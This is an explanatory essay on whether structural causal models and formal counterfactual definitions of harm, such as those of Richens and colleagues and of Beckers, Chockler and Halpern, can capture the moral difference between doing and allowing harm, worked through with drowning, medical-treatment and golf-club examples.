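# Whether structural causal models can capture the moral difference between doing and allowing harm

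## Doing, allowing and causal models: the question explained

Moral philosophers distinguish doing harm, or bringing it about, from allowing harm, or letting it happen. Someone who holds a swimmer's head under water until he drowns does harm, while someone who watches a swimmer drown without throwing him a rope that is within reach allows it. In both cases the swimmer would have lived if the agent had behaved differently, but many people think drowning him is much harder to justify than failing to throw the rope.

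Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes doing harm from allowing it, so these provisional definitions rely on examples. A person does harm when their conduct is relevant to a harm in the way that pushing someone under water is relevant to their drowning. A person allows harm when their conduct is relevant only because it doesn't prevent the harm, or in a way that counts morally as not preventing it. The last clause covers cases such as a doctor who unplugs one patient's respirator to save five others. She acts, but many people would say she lets the first patient die.

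The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing is the claim that, other things equal, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The modern debate began with Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Fiona Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* illustrates the doctrine with a rescue worker who is driving two badly injured men to hospital. In one version, a third man, Charlie, is trapped in the path of a rolling boulder, and the two passengers would die if the driver stopped to free him. It seems permissible to drive on. In the other version, the boulder blocks the road, and the driver can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it towards Charlie. This seems impermissible, although in both versions two men live and one dies. Woollard thinks that giving up the doctrine would mean drastically revising ordinary morality, because we would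 have to accept either that we may kill to protect our own projects or that we must constantly make sacrifices to save strangers.

Many philosophers still reject it. Foot's *Killing and Letting Die* names James Rachels, Michael Tooley and Jonathan Bennett among them. Rachels's argument, from 1975, is the best known. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in meaning to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* collects the replies. Shelly Kagan objects that a factor can matter in general without making a difference in every pair of cases. Warren Quinn's reply is more useful here because it clarifies what the doctrine claims. The doctrine is about how much justification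 an act needs, and Smith and Jones have none. Quinn compares the police, who need less reason than a private citizen to enter your home without permission. If they break in with no good reason, their act is if anything worse than a private citizen's.

Computer scientists came to the subject through autonomous systems. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) point out that the proposal for Europe's AI Act referred to "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and that autonomous systems, unlike people, have no informal understanding of harm to rely on. In their example, a car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, but the car's driver needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. The question is whether the car harmed him, given that he would have been worse off if it had done nothing.

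To answer such questions, researchers represent the situation as a structural causal model and compare what happened with a default, which may be an action (often doing nothing) or a level of well-being. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) still takes this approach, defining the harm an AI expects from a decision relative to a baseline decision. When the default is inaction, the calculation produces a distinction that closely resembles the one between doing and allowing. That distinction may already be in the causal facts, or whoever chose the default may have introduced it.

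### Neighbouring distinctions

The difference between doing and allowing harm may not be the difference between moving and keeping still, even though pushing is a movement and not throwing a rope is the lack of one. Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest that the two distinctions don't always match. An actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance, and it would be odd to say that he merely allows it to be spoiled. A benefactor who calls her attorney to cancel a direct debit has done something, but if a starving child then dies for lack of the money, she seems to have let the child die. Philosophers disagree about both cases.

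Whether someone intends a harm is also separate from whether he does or allows it. A driver who runs someone over without noticing kills her without intending to, while a man who watches a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune intends a death that he only allows. The doctrine of double effect concerns intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, one may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good end when one may not cause the same harm as a means to that end. Foot compared the two doctrines as explanations of a pair of cases. A judge can prevent a riot that will kill five people only by framing and executing an innocent man, and the driver of a runaway trolley can steer away from five people only by running over one. Most of us would forbid the judge to do this but permit the driver to steer. Double effect could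 explain why, since the judge needs his victim's death and the driver doesn't. Foot thought the explanation was the distinction between doing and allowing, because the judge chooses between killing one and letting five die, while the driver chooses between killing one and killing five.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm is most easily confused with the distinction between wrong and permissible conduct. People commonly accept killing in self-defence, which is doing harm, and failing to feed one's children is appalling even though it is allowing harm. If "doing" simply meant "being involved in the worse way", the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing would be true by definition and of no interest. Few people say they use the word this way, but how they classify cases suggests that some do.

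### Causal models and actual causes

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that specify how each depends on the others. It is used to compute what would happen if someone intervened to set some of the variables. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) gives the standard form. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, while each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value. A context, u, assigns a value to every exogenous variable. If the equations contain no loops, they can be solved in order, so the context determines the values of all the endogenous variables.

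An intervention, written X ← x, strikes out the equation for X, puts X = x in its place and leaves the other equations alone. The formula

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x] φ

means that in model M and context u, φ would hold if someone set X to x. The equations run in one direction only. As McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, explains, an equation for Y in terms of X gives the effect on Y of intervening on X, and is silent about the reverse. McDonald also keeps the formal model apart from its interpretation, which is the assignment of real-world content to the variables. Until someone supplies an interpretation, X = 1 is not about pushes or ropes or anything else.

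With this in hand one can define a but-for cause, an event without which the outcome would not have occurred. X = x is a but-for cause of φ in (M, u) when

(M, u) ⊨ X = x ∧ φ, and for some other value x′, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] ¬φ.

X = x is a but-for cause of φ if both happened and φ would not have happened had X taken some other value. Courts use this test, but it fails when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Halpern illustrates this with an old example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle, so she plainly broke it. But her throw is not a but-for cause, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she had not thrown.

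An actual cause is a cause in one particular case, under a definition designed to handle backup causes. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005) tested for dependence in imagined circumstances, sometimes setting other variables to values they never had. This counted some odd things as causes, so Halpern's stricter, modified version allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. X = x (where X may be several variables) is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) when three conditions hold.

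- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x ∧ φ. The cause and the effect both happened.
- AC2: there is a set W of endogenous variables, with actual values w, and a setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If one freezes W as it actually was and changes X, the effect goes away.
- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together be a cause of the fire.

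To apply this to the bottle, Halpern adds variables for whose rock hits. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, and Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's doesn't hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. Billy's rock did not in fact hit, so we may freeze that fact. If we then take away Suzy's throw, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not an actual cause, because if we take it away, the bottle still shatters whatever we freeze.

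The same move helps with a case that has troubled moral philosophers. An assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, stands ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Sassan has obviously done harm, even though Victor would have died anyway. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* uses the case against every account on which someone does harm only if the harm would not have happened otherwise. If we hold fixed the fact that Baxter never fired and remove Sassan's shot, Victor lives, so the shot is an actual cause of his death. Causal models therefore have a real advantage over a simple but-for test in cases of this kind.

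### A push, a rope and a death

Ann pushes Carl, who cannot swim, into deep water. Ben is standing on the bank with a rope and could pull Carl out. He doesn't, and Carl drowns. Let P = 1 if Ann pushes, R = 1 if Ben throws the rope, and D = 1 if Carl dies, with 0 for the opposite in each case. The context settles what Ann and Ben do. One equation covers the rest:

D = P × (1 − R)

Carl dies if Ann pushes him and Ben doesn't rescue him. The equation has four cases.

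| P (push) | R (rope) | D (death) | Situation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | What happened |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Ann doesn't push |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Ann pushes, Ben throws the rope |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Ann doesn't push, Ben throws the rope anyway |

Setting P to 0 and leaving R alone gives D = 0 × 1 = 0, so P = 1, Ann's push, is a but-for cause of Carl's death. Setting R to 1 and leaving P alone gives D = 1 × 0 = 0, so R = 0, Ben's failure to throw, is also a but-for cause. Halpern proves that every but-for cause of this simple sort is an actual cause, because W in AC2 can be empty, in which case no variables are frozen and AC2 becomes the but-for test. Ann's push and Ben's failure are therefore both actual causes of Carl's death, for the same reason and in the same sense.

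Let Q = 1 − R, so that Q = 1 means that Ben keeps hold of the rope. The equation then becomes D = P × Q. P and Q play identical roles in it, so we can tell which one represents the push only from how the variables are interpreted.

The problem gets worse with more people. If a second bystander with a rope stands on the bank, his failure to throw it is a cause alongside Ben's, since either rope would have saved Carl. If there is instead a second pusher, and either push was enough to send Carl in, neither push is a cause on its own. Removing one leaves the other, and freezing other variables doesn't help. Under the modified definition, the two pushes are a cause only jointly, and each is "part of a cause", while Ben's failure is still a complete cause. Halpern would reply, fairly, that what we ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in his sense. But the formal difference between a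 cause and part of a cause clearly isn't the moral difference, since here failing to save Carl counts as a complete cause and pushing him in counts only as part of one.

One could deny that Ben caused anything. On this view, doing harm means causing it, allowing harm means only failing to prevent it, and the definition of causation is wrong to include omissions. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, we hold people responsible when houseplants die because nobody watered them or children can't read because nobody taught them, and it is natural to say that these failures caused the results. Most current theories of causation also count such failures as causes. There may be a narrower sense of "cause" that fits only doings, but no one has made clear what it is.

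Halpern and Hitchcock discuss this dispute in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), using a case of the same form. Flowers die in hot weather because a neighbour doesn't water them: D = H × (1 − W). Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, both the heat and the neighbour's failure are causes. Some philosophers (Helen Beebee, Michael Moore) deny that omissions are causes; others (David Lewis, Jonathan Schaffer) accept them as genuine causes; Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give them a secondary status; and Sarah McGrath makes it depend on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock can reproduce all of these positions by adding a normality ordering, which ranks possible situations from more to less normal, and adjusting it to fit each one. The equation stays the same, so the parties agree about the causal structure, and any difference between the heat and the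 neighbour's failure comes from the ranking.

### Three tests

Halpern says that he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition of causation is the right one, and that the most one can hope for is to show that it is useful. A definition meant to capture a moral distinction must meet a higher standard. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* says that defenders of the doctrine must analyse the distinction and then show that it matters morally. The analysis must also reach its results without making the doctrine true by definition. These three tests apply equally to a philosopher's account and a computer scientist's formula.

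A definition passes the sorting test if it classifies cases correctly. It should classify Ann as doing harm and Ben as allowing it, and it should also work for cases involving backup assassins, actors who stay at home and doctors who unplug respirators. The only standard of correctness here is people's considered judgments, which are firmer in some cases than in others, so a mistake about the respirator matters less than a mistake about the push. Actual causation fails in the easiest case because it puts Ann and Ben in the same category.

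The independence test requires the definition to sort cases without being given the moral answer beforehand. A modeller could pass the sorting test just by writing "doing" next to P and "allowing" next to R, but the answer can also be built in less obviously. In *Causes and Explanations* only endogenous variables can be causes, so oxygen is never a cause of a fire if the modeller leaves it out or treats it as background. If the modeller treats Ben's rope as background in the same way, Ann's push becomes the only cause of Carl's death. The ranking of situations by normality and the choice of default can also be used to build in the answer. None of these inputs is illegitimate in itself. Every model needs someone to specify what happened and what could have happened, and reporting who moved requires no moral judgement. A definition fails the independence test when the only way to choose its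 inputs is to decide first who had a duty to do what.

To pass the last test, the explanation test, a definition must explain why the sorting matters morally. Sorting agents by whether they moved their bodies seems to fail this test, because it is hard to see why contracting a muscle should make a death harder to justify. Yet it would easily pass the independence test and get many everyday cases right. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, looks for the explanation in people's rights, as Foot and Woollard also do. Bennett and Kagan argue that no account can both match our intuitive line between doing and allowing and show that the line is morally relevant. If they are right, no definition, causal or otherwise, can pass both the sorting test and the explanation test.

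## Defining harm by comparison with a default

The formal definitions of harm grew out of the counterfactual comparative account in philosophy, on which an act harms someone if she would have been better off on balance had the agent not performed it. In 2022 two teams formalized this account using structural causal models. One team's definition uses a default action, and the other's uses a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. Each team then published objections to the other's definition, many of them about people who stand by while something bad happens.

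### Utility lost against a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from two treatments for a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Since 80% of patients recover with either treatment, recovery rates alone give no reason to prefer one. Doctors, according to Richens and colleagues, systematically favour Treatment 1. Some patients who die after Treatment 2 would have survived untreated, but no one who dies after Treatment 1 would have.

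To put a number on this, let a be the agent's action, x the circumstances, y the outcome and U the utility of the person affected. Let ā be the default action and Y_ā the outcome that would have followed if the agent had taken it. The harm of a is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y′. The calculation begins with what actually happened, which is evidence about hidden facts, such as whether this patient would have recovered without help. One then puts the default action into the model in place of the real one, leaves the hidden facts alone, and sees what outcome follows. The harm is the utility lost by comparison, and it counts as zero wherever the default would have been no better. Benefit comes from the same formula with the subtraction reversed. Averaging over outcomes gives the harm or benefit to expect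 before acting.

For the two treatments, Richens and colleagues assume three independent hidden facts about each patient. Half the patients are robust and recover without treatment, 40% resist Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2. A patient on Treatment 1 survives if he is robust or not resistant, and a patient on Treatment 2 survives if he is not allergic. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the default be no treatment.

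| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient recovers | 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Expected harm: dies, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Expected benefit: lives, but would have died untreated | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last row is an instance of a theorem. For any action, writing b for benefit,

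E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x] = E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x].

Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default, here 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. This is because max{0, z} − max{0, −z} = z for any number z, so subtracting harm from benefit in each possible case leaves only the difference in utility. An agent who maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit, which is why Richens and colleagues propose an objective that penalises harm.

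The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. If only frail patients were allergic, Treatment 2 would harm nobody, and if only robust patients were, it would harm 20%. The recovery rate would be 80% in every case, so it does not determine the harm. No trial can show which possibility is true, because the same patient cannot be both treated and left untreated. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* describes the same problem for AI systems: an observer who sees a system's decisions and their results can put bounds on the harm the system expects from a decision, but cannot in general determine the exact amount. Harm in this sense is a fact about causal structure that outcome statistics do not settle, so a causal model is at least the right kind of tool for stating it.

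Under Treatment 2 the doctor's drug kills some patients, while under Treatment 1 the disease kills some and the doctor only fails to stop it. The formula seems to capture this familiar moral difference, but it counts only half of the patients whom Treatment 2 kills. The other half were frail as well as allergic, so the disease would have killed them without the drug. They are no worse off than under the default, so the formula leaves them out of the total.

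### Causing an outcome below a default utility

Beckers and colleagues can count those patients because they replace the but-for test with a contrastive form of actual causation. X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′ if changing X from x to x′, perhaps with other variables held at their actual values, changes the outcome from o to o′. Let u(o) be the utility of outcome o for the person, and d the default utility. Then X = x harms that person if H1 and H2 hold for some alternative x′, and *strictly* harms her if H3 holds as well.

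- H1: u(o) < d. The actual outcome is worse than the default utility.
- H2: for some outcome o′, X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′, and u(o) < u(o′). The agent's conduct caused this outcome instead of a better one.
- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would have happened under x′ with nothing frozen. The alternative would not in fact have turned out worse.

The self-driving car that steers into the fence shows why the definition has a third condition, H3. Suppose that the driver, Bob, has utility 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary vehicle. If we hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the vehicle but remove the steering, Bob is unhurt, so the car harmed him if the default utility is 1. But if the car had done nothing, it would have hit the vehicle and left him with 0, so H3 fails and the harm is not strict. Bob disagrees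 because he thinks he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If we add an alert to the car's options and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict. Beckers and colleagues aim to show exactly where Bob and the manufacturer differ, not to settle who is right. Under the formula of Richens and colleagues, with inaction as the default, the car did Bob no harm and gave him a benefit of 0.5.

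In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) extend the definition to amounts of harm. The amount is max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}, using the alternative that makes it largest. They then return to the two treatments, with being cured as the default utility, and get different numbers. Treatment 2 harms 20% of patients, because it causes every death that follows it, including the deaths of patients the disease would have killed later. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% of patients die after taking it and four in five of them would have survived on Treatment 2 (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16). The remaining 4% would have died whatever the doctor did.

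The harm for Treatments 1 and 2 is therefore 0 and 10% on one definition, and 16% and 20% on the other. Neither pair matches the harm the doctor does, in the sense of "doing" that matters for the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. He kills 20% of patients with Treatment 2 and none with Treatment 1, though with Treatment 1 he lets some die whom Treatment 2 would have saved. One can get these figures by combining the two approaches, keeping actual causation but making the absence of treatment the only alternative. Giving Treatment 2 rather than nothing causes death in 20% of patients, and giving Treatment 1 rather than nothing never does. At least in this example, a causal model can therefore express the count that a defender of the doctrine would want, provided that someone has identified giving no treatment as the default.

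### Golf clubs and robberies

The philosopher Ben Bradley has raised two kinds of counterexample to the counterfactual comparative account, and both teams try to answer them. In the first, Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so on the bare account she harms him. Almost nobody believes this, because she only fails to benefit him.

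The causal model has one equation, Y = A, which means that Bob has the clubs if Alice gives them to him. Richens and colleagues treat not giving the clubs as the default action. Alice took the default action, so the actual and default outcomes are the same and the harm is zero, whatever Bob's preferences. Beckers and colleagues tell the story about Batman and Robin, and set the default utility to Robin's utility without the clubs. H2 still holds because Batman's keeping the clubs caused Robin to go without them, but H1 fails because Robin's utility is no lower than the default.

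Both teams then change the story. In one version, Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, so the default becomes handing over the clubs and the harm of keeping them rises from 0 to 1. In another, Robin is the long-serving caddy of a professional golfer who has bought him clubs before every season, so the default utility includes a new set. In a third, a diner leaves no tip, which harms the waiter in the United States, where he expects one, but not in countries where he wouldn't. The equation is still Y = A in every version. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that the causal structure is the same and that the default accounts for the difference in harm. Neither team offers a general method for choosing the default.

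In Bradley's other kind of case, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice hadn't. Let A = 1 if Alice robs him, E = 1 if Eve does, and B = 1 if he keeps his clubs:

E = 1 − A
B = (1 − A) × (1 − E)

The actual values are A = 1, E = 0 and B = 0. Setting A to its default of 0 makes E = 1, and B is still 0. Because another thief would have stolen from Bob anyway, he is no worse off than under the default, and the basic formula gives Alice's theft a harm of zero.

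Richens and colleagues respond with path-specific harm, which is harm computed only along causal routes that the modeller chooses. The effects of the default action spread along the chosen arrows in the causal graph, while every other arrow carries its actual value. Here the modeller leaves out the arrow from Alice's act to Eve's, so Eve's act stays at 0. Setting A to 0 now gives B = 1, so the direct harm of the robbery is 1. Beckers and colleagues need no such addition, because actual causation already lets them hold E at 0, as with the backup assassin. H1 and H2 then follow if having the clubs is the default utility, and H3 holds because Bob would have been no worse off if Alice had left him alone.

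### The dispute between the two teams

The two definitions give the same answer about the robbery but reach it differently. Beckers and colleagues consider every alternative action and every permitted way of freezing variables, and they find harm if any combination yields it. Richens and colleagues require the modeller to specify one default and one set of paths, which together they call a harm query. Most of the disagreement is about which approach is worse.

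Beckers and colleagues begin their criticism with a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient. The patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than his original illness. The doctor clearly harmed him, though accidentally. But the obvious default action is to follow the clinical guidelines. The doctor did exactly that, so comparing his action with the default gives a harm of zero. A default utility avoids this problem because it need not be the utility of any particular action.

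Richens and colleagues reply that they never called the default harmless. An action does no harm *compared with itself*, just as a drug has no effect compared with the same drug. Someone who asks whether the medicine hurt the patient wants a comparison with no treatment, and against that default the harm is positive. This answers the objection as stated, but it also means that the model does not determine whether the doctor harmed the patient until someone chooses the comparison. In this case, the judgment that the doctor did harm him is a large part of the reason for choosing one comparison over the other.

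Their own main counterexample is about a drowning soldier. His officer stands on the bank, with a responsibility to help if he can, and two enemy sharpshooters are watching the river. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays where he is and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Let R = 1 if the officer attempts a rescue, S₁ = 1 and S₂ = 1 if the first and second sharpshooters fire, and D = 1 if the soldier dies:

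S₁ = R
S₂ = 1 − R
D = 1 − R × (1 − S₁) × (1 − S₂)

The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But the first sharpshooter did not in fact fire, so Beckers and colleagues can hold S₁ fixed at 0. If R is then set to 1, the second sharpshooter doesn't fire either and the soldier lives, so the officer's failure to attempt a rescue is an actual cause of the death. The default utility must be higher than the utility of being dead, or the man who fired the shot would have done no harm either. So H1 and H2 hold, and by this definition the officer harmed the soldier. H3 doesn't change this verdict, because a rescue attempt would have turned out equally badly and the condition permits ties.

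This is a good counterexample, because the officer could not have prevented the death and so it is doubtful that he even allowed it. But it also creates a difficulty for Richens and colleagues. Without the second sharpshooter, the soldier drowns unless someone rescues him, and the equations are the same as in the robbery, with the officer's staying on the bank in place of Alice's theft and the first sharpshooter in place of Eve. Both agents do harm if we freeze the backup, and neither does otherwise. Richens and colleagues freeze Eve but not the sharpshooter. They grant that one could compute a path-specific harm for the officer that leaves out his effect on the first sharpshooter, but say that intuitively this isn't the harm we are interested in. They may be right, but nothing in the equations supports this, and the plain difference between the cases is that Alice takes something from Bob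 while the officer stands still.

Beckers and colleagues had already objected that choosing paths gives the modeller extra freedom to tailor the results, and they asked for a principled way to choose. Richens and colleagues reply that statisticians who study how a treatment works also specify a baseline and a set of paths, and nobody objects. They regard "Did Alice harm Bob?" as ambiguous between her direct effect on him and her overall effect, and they use the overall effect for a mercy killing whose equations match those of a robbery. The analogy with statistics is fair but limited, because a statistician can report direct and indirect effects without deciding which matters more, while a person who wants to know whether an agent violated a prohibition on doing harm needs one answer.

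*Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measured harm depends on the choice of comparison. It measures harm by the fraction of people whom a treatment makes worse off, and separates the treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may affect health through its toxicity and also apart from it. In the paper's example, the population has two equal groups. In the first, the direct effect lowers the outcome from 1 to 0 and the indirect effect raises it back to 1. In the second, the direct effect raises the outcome from 0 to 1 and the indirect effect lowers it back to 0. The treatment as a whole makes nobody worse off, so the total harm is zero, but the direct and indirect harms are each one half. Even a randomised trial can only put bounds on these fractions, because they compare different possible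 outcomes for the same person.

Default utilities also have a drawback. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, Bob has $1, and Alice hacks into his credit card and takes K dollars. His colleague Eve feels sorry for him and gives him K dollars. The natural default utility is that of having $1, which Bob still has, so H1 fails and the definition implies that Alice has done no harm. To get a harm of K, the default must be at least 1 + K dollars, which means that the well-being Bob was supposedly entitled to expect rises with the amount Alice chose to steal. The path-specific formula gives K directly, because it leaves Eve's gift in place and removes only the theft.

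The two teams disagree more about the medical case. Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, and anyone trying to minimise harm would have to prefer this to giving Treatment 2. They consider that preference inappropriate and contrary to medical practice. Richens and colleagues point out that researchers normally measure a medicine's harms against a placebo. If another drug would have worked better for some patients, people say the first drug was less beneficial for them, not that it was harmful. Both points seem right, since people judge medicines against doing nothing but also think it would be terrible for a hospital to do nothing. These judgments conflict only if "harm" has to cover everything that is wrong with leaving people to die.

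### Failing to benefit and allowing harm

Both definitions are meant to distinguish harming someone from merely failing to benefit him. That distinction differs from the one between doing harm and allowing it. When Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, he suffers no harm that she could have prevented. A bystander who lets someone drown also fails to benefit him, but in this case the bystander is allowing the water to harm him.

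Richens and colleagues have no separate category for allowing harm. They suggest that Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not, by inaction, "allow humanity to come to harm" could refer to harming by inaction or to failing to benefit. They omit the ordinary reading, that the robot must not let something else harm humanity. They also discuss a passer-by with no duty of care who decides not to treat a patient, who then dies. The default is not to treat, so harm and benefit are both zero. They say the passer-by "failed to benefit the patient", but add that this may also be reprehensible.

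The difference is easier to see with Ann, who pushed Carl into deep water, and Ben, who kept hold of his rope while Carl drowned. We can treat inaction as the default action, and set the default utility for Carl at the utility of being alive and for Bob at the utility of having no clubs.

| | Harm compared with inaction | H1 and H2 | Ordinary description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann pushes Carl in | 1 | Harm | Does harm |
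| Ben keeps hold of the rope | 0 | Harm | Allows harm |
| Alice keeps her golf clubs | 0 | No harm | Fails to benefit |

The ordinary descriptions distinguish three kinds of conduct, but each definition distinguishes only two. The definition that compares conduct with inaction groups Ben with Alice. The definition that uses a default utility groups him with Ann, because the default utility describes how well Carl should be faring and is the same for everyone whose conduct affects him. If it is high enough for Ann's push to count as a harm, Ben's inaction also counts as one.

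Richens and colleagues use this feature in a second story about golf clubs, though they draw a different lesson from it. Alice again keeps her clubs, and this time Eve robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But then Alice also harmed Bob, since Eve wouldn't have robbed him if Alice had given him her clubs. Richens and colleagues find this absurd and say that Alice failed to benefit him. It would be more accurate to say that she unknowingly failed to prevent a harm. The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing requires a distinction between Eve and Alice, and the story shows that the default utility can't provide it.

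One could use both defaults together, in two stages. The first stage checks whether the outcome is below the default utility and whether the agent's conduct caused it. If so, the second checks whether the agent did worse by the victim than inaction would have done. Ann did, so she does harm, while Ben did not and so allows it. Alice, in the original story, is excluded at the first stage. These classifications are all correct, but the second stage works only if the default action is always inaction, and Richens and colleagues sometimes use a different default. In one of their examples, the guidelines require Treatment 1, but a doctor gives nothing and the patient dies. They make Treatment 1 the default. The patient must have been frail, since he died untreated, and Treatment 1 would have saved him with probability 0.6, so the doctor's harm is 0.6. It is reasonable to hold the doctor responsible,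 but he let the patient die, and the measure doesn't distinguish this from killing him because it calculates the harm in the same way as for a poisoning.

A similar shift occurs in *Quantifying Harm*, in a case that moral philosophers use to argue for the doctrine. A hospital could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. Beckers and colleagues take as the default that Billy and the patients all stay in their current state of health. They conclude that taking the organs harms Billy while leaving him alone harms no one. But their own conditions imply that leaving Billy alone harms the five patients. A patient who dies is worse off than he is now, so H1 holds, and a transplant would have saved him, so H2 holds as well. To reach their conclusion, they need to set the patients' default lower, at death, which is the outcome if the hospital does nothing. The default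 utility is then in effect an inaction baseline, and that baseline is why killing Billy counts as a harm and letting the five die does not.

### Other comparisons

Some later work uses a comparator other than inaction. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) compare each new treatment with the current standard of care and define its harm as the probability that a patient ends up worse off than he would have been on that standard. They show that such comparisons can form a cycle. Their example uses invented figures for latent tuberculosis and ranks six outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

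| | Outcomes, with rank in brackets | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No treatment | 1/6 die within a year (1); 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2); 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3); 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

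Strong antibiotics leave between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients worse off than no treatment would, and all the others better off. The exact fraction depends on how each patient would fare both with and without the treatment, which a trial doesn't reveal. A doctor who switches treatments whenever benefit is at least as likely as harm will therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics. Weak antibiotics compare with strong ones in the same way, so he will switch again. But weak antibiotics leave between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off than no treatment would, so two apparent improvements have led him to a treatment that is more likely to harm than to help, compared with no treatment.

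The circle arises because this measure counts a small loss as much as a large one. Sawant and Stensrud include Richens and colleagues among the users of the definition, but the formula Richens and colleagues use measures expected utility lost, and their theorem still holds. If the ranks are the utilities, all three treatments have the same expected utility, and benefit and harm balance exactly in each comparison. A single fixed default prevents any circle, since each treatment then gets one number. The choice of default still matters a great deal. Since the treatments have equal expected utility, a doctor who gave harm any extra weight would stay with whichever was already standard.

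Sawant and Stensrud recommend dropping counterfactual comparisons for individuals and calling a treatment harmful only if it lowers expected utility. This definition guarantees a consistent ranking once someone has fixed the utilities, and a trial can measure expected utility. But it loses the distinction that Richens and colleagues began with. Treatments 1 and 2 both raise expected utility from 0.5 to 0.8, so neither counts as harmful, although one of them kills a fifth of the people who take it.

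Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the counterfactual comparison and use it to train decision rules that act repeatedly. For an action a and a reference action a′, in circumstances x, the harm rate is

HR(x; a, a′) = Pr(Y(a) < Y(a′) | X = x),

the probability that a person does worse under a than she would have done under a′. The designer puts the actions in order beforehand, for example by severity or cost, and either fixes the reference action or takes it from an existing policy. In a small illustration, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery throughout gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. With surgery only at the first point, the total falls to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

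Li and colleagues also test the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. The possible actions are four groups of drug combinations, one of which is the reference. A policy trained only on outcomes scores 6.063 with a harm rate of 0.268. In one setting of their method, which subtracts a penalty for harm, the score falls to 5.112 and the harm rate to 0.081. These results are useful for choosing between drugs, but they don't bear on the difference between doing and allowing harm, because every option, including the reference, is a treatment. The same is true of their example from education, where a school can expel a disruptive pupil, put him in detention or give him a tutor. Expulsion may harm him compared with tutoring, but tutoring is also something the school does.

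## What counts as doing nothing

Comparing an agent's conduct with inaction requires deciding what inaction would have been. Moral philosophers met this problem long before computer scientists did, because several of them tried to define doing and allowing harm by what would have happened without the agent. On their definitions, the agent did the harm if it would not have occurred without her, and only allowed it if it would have occurred anyway.

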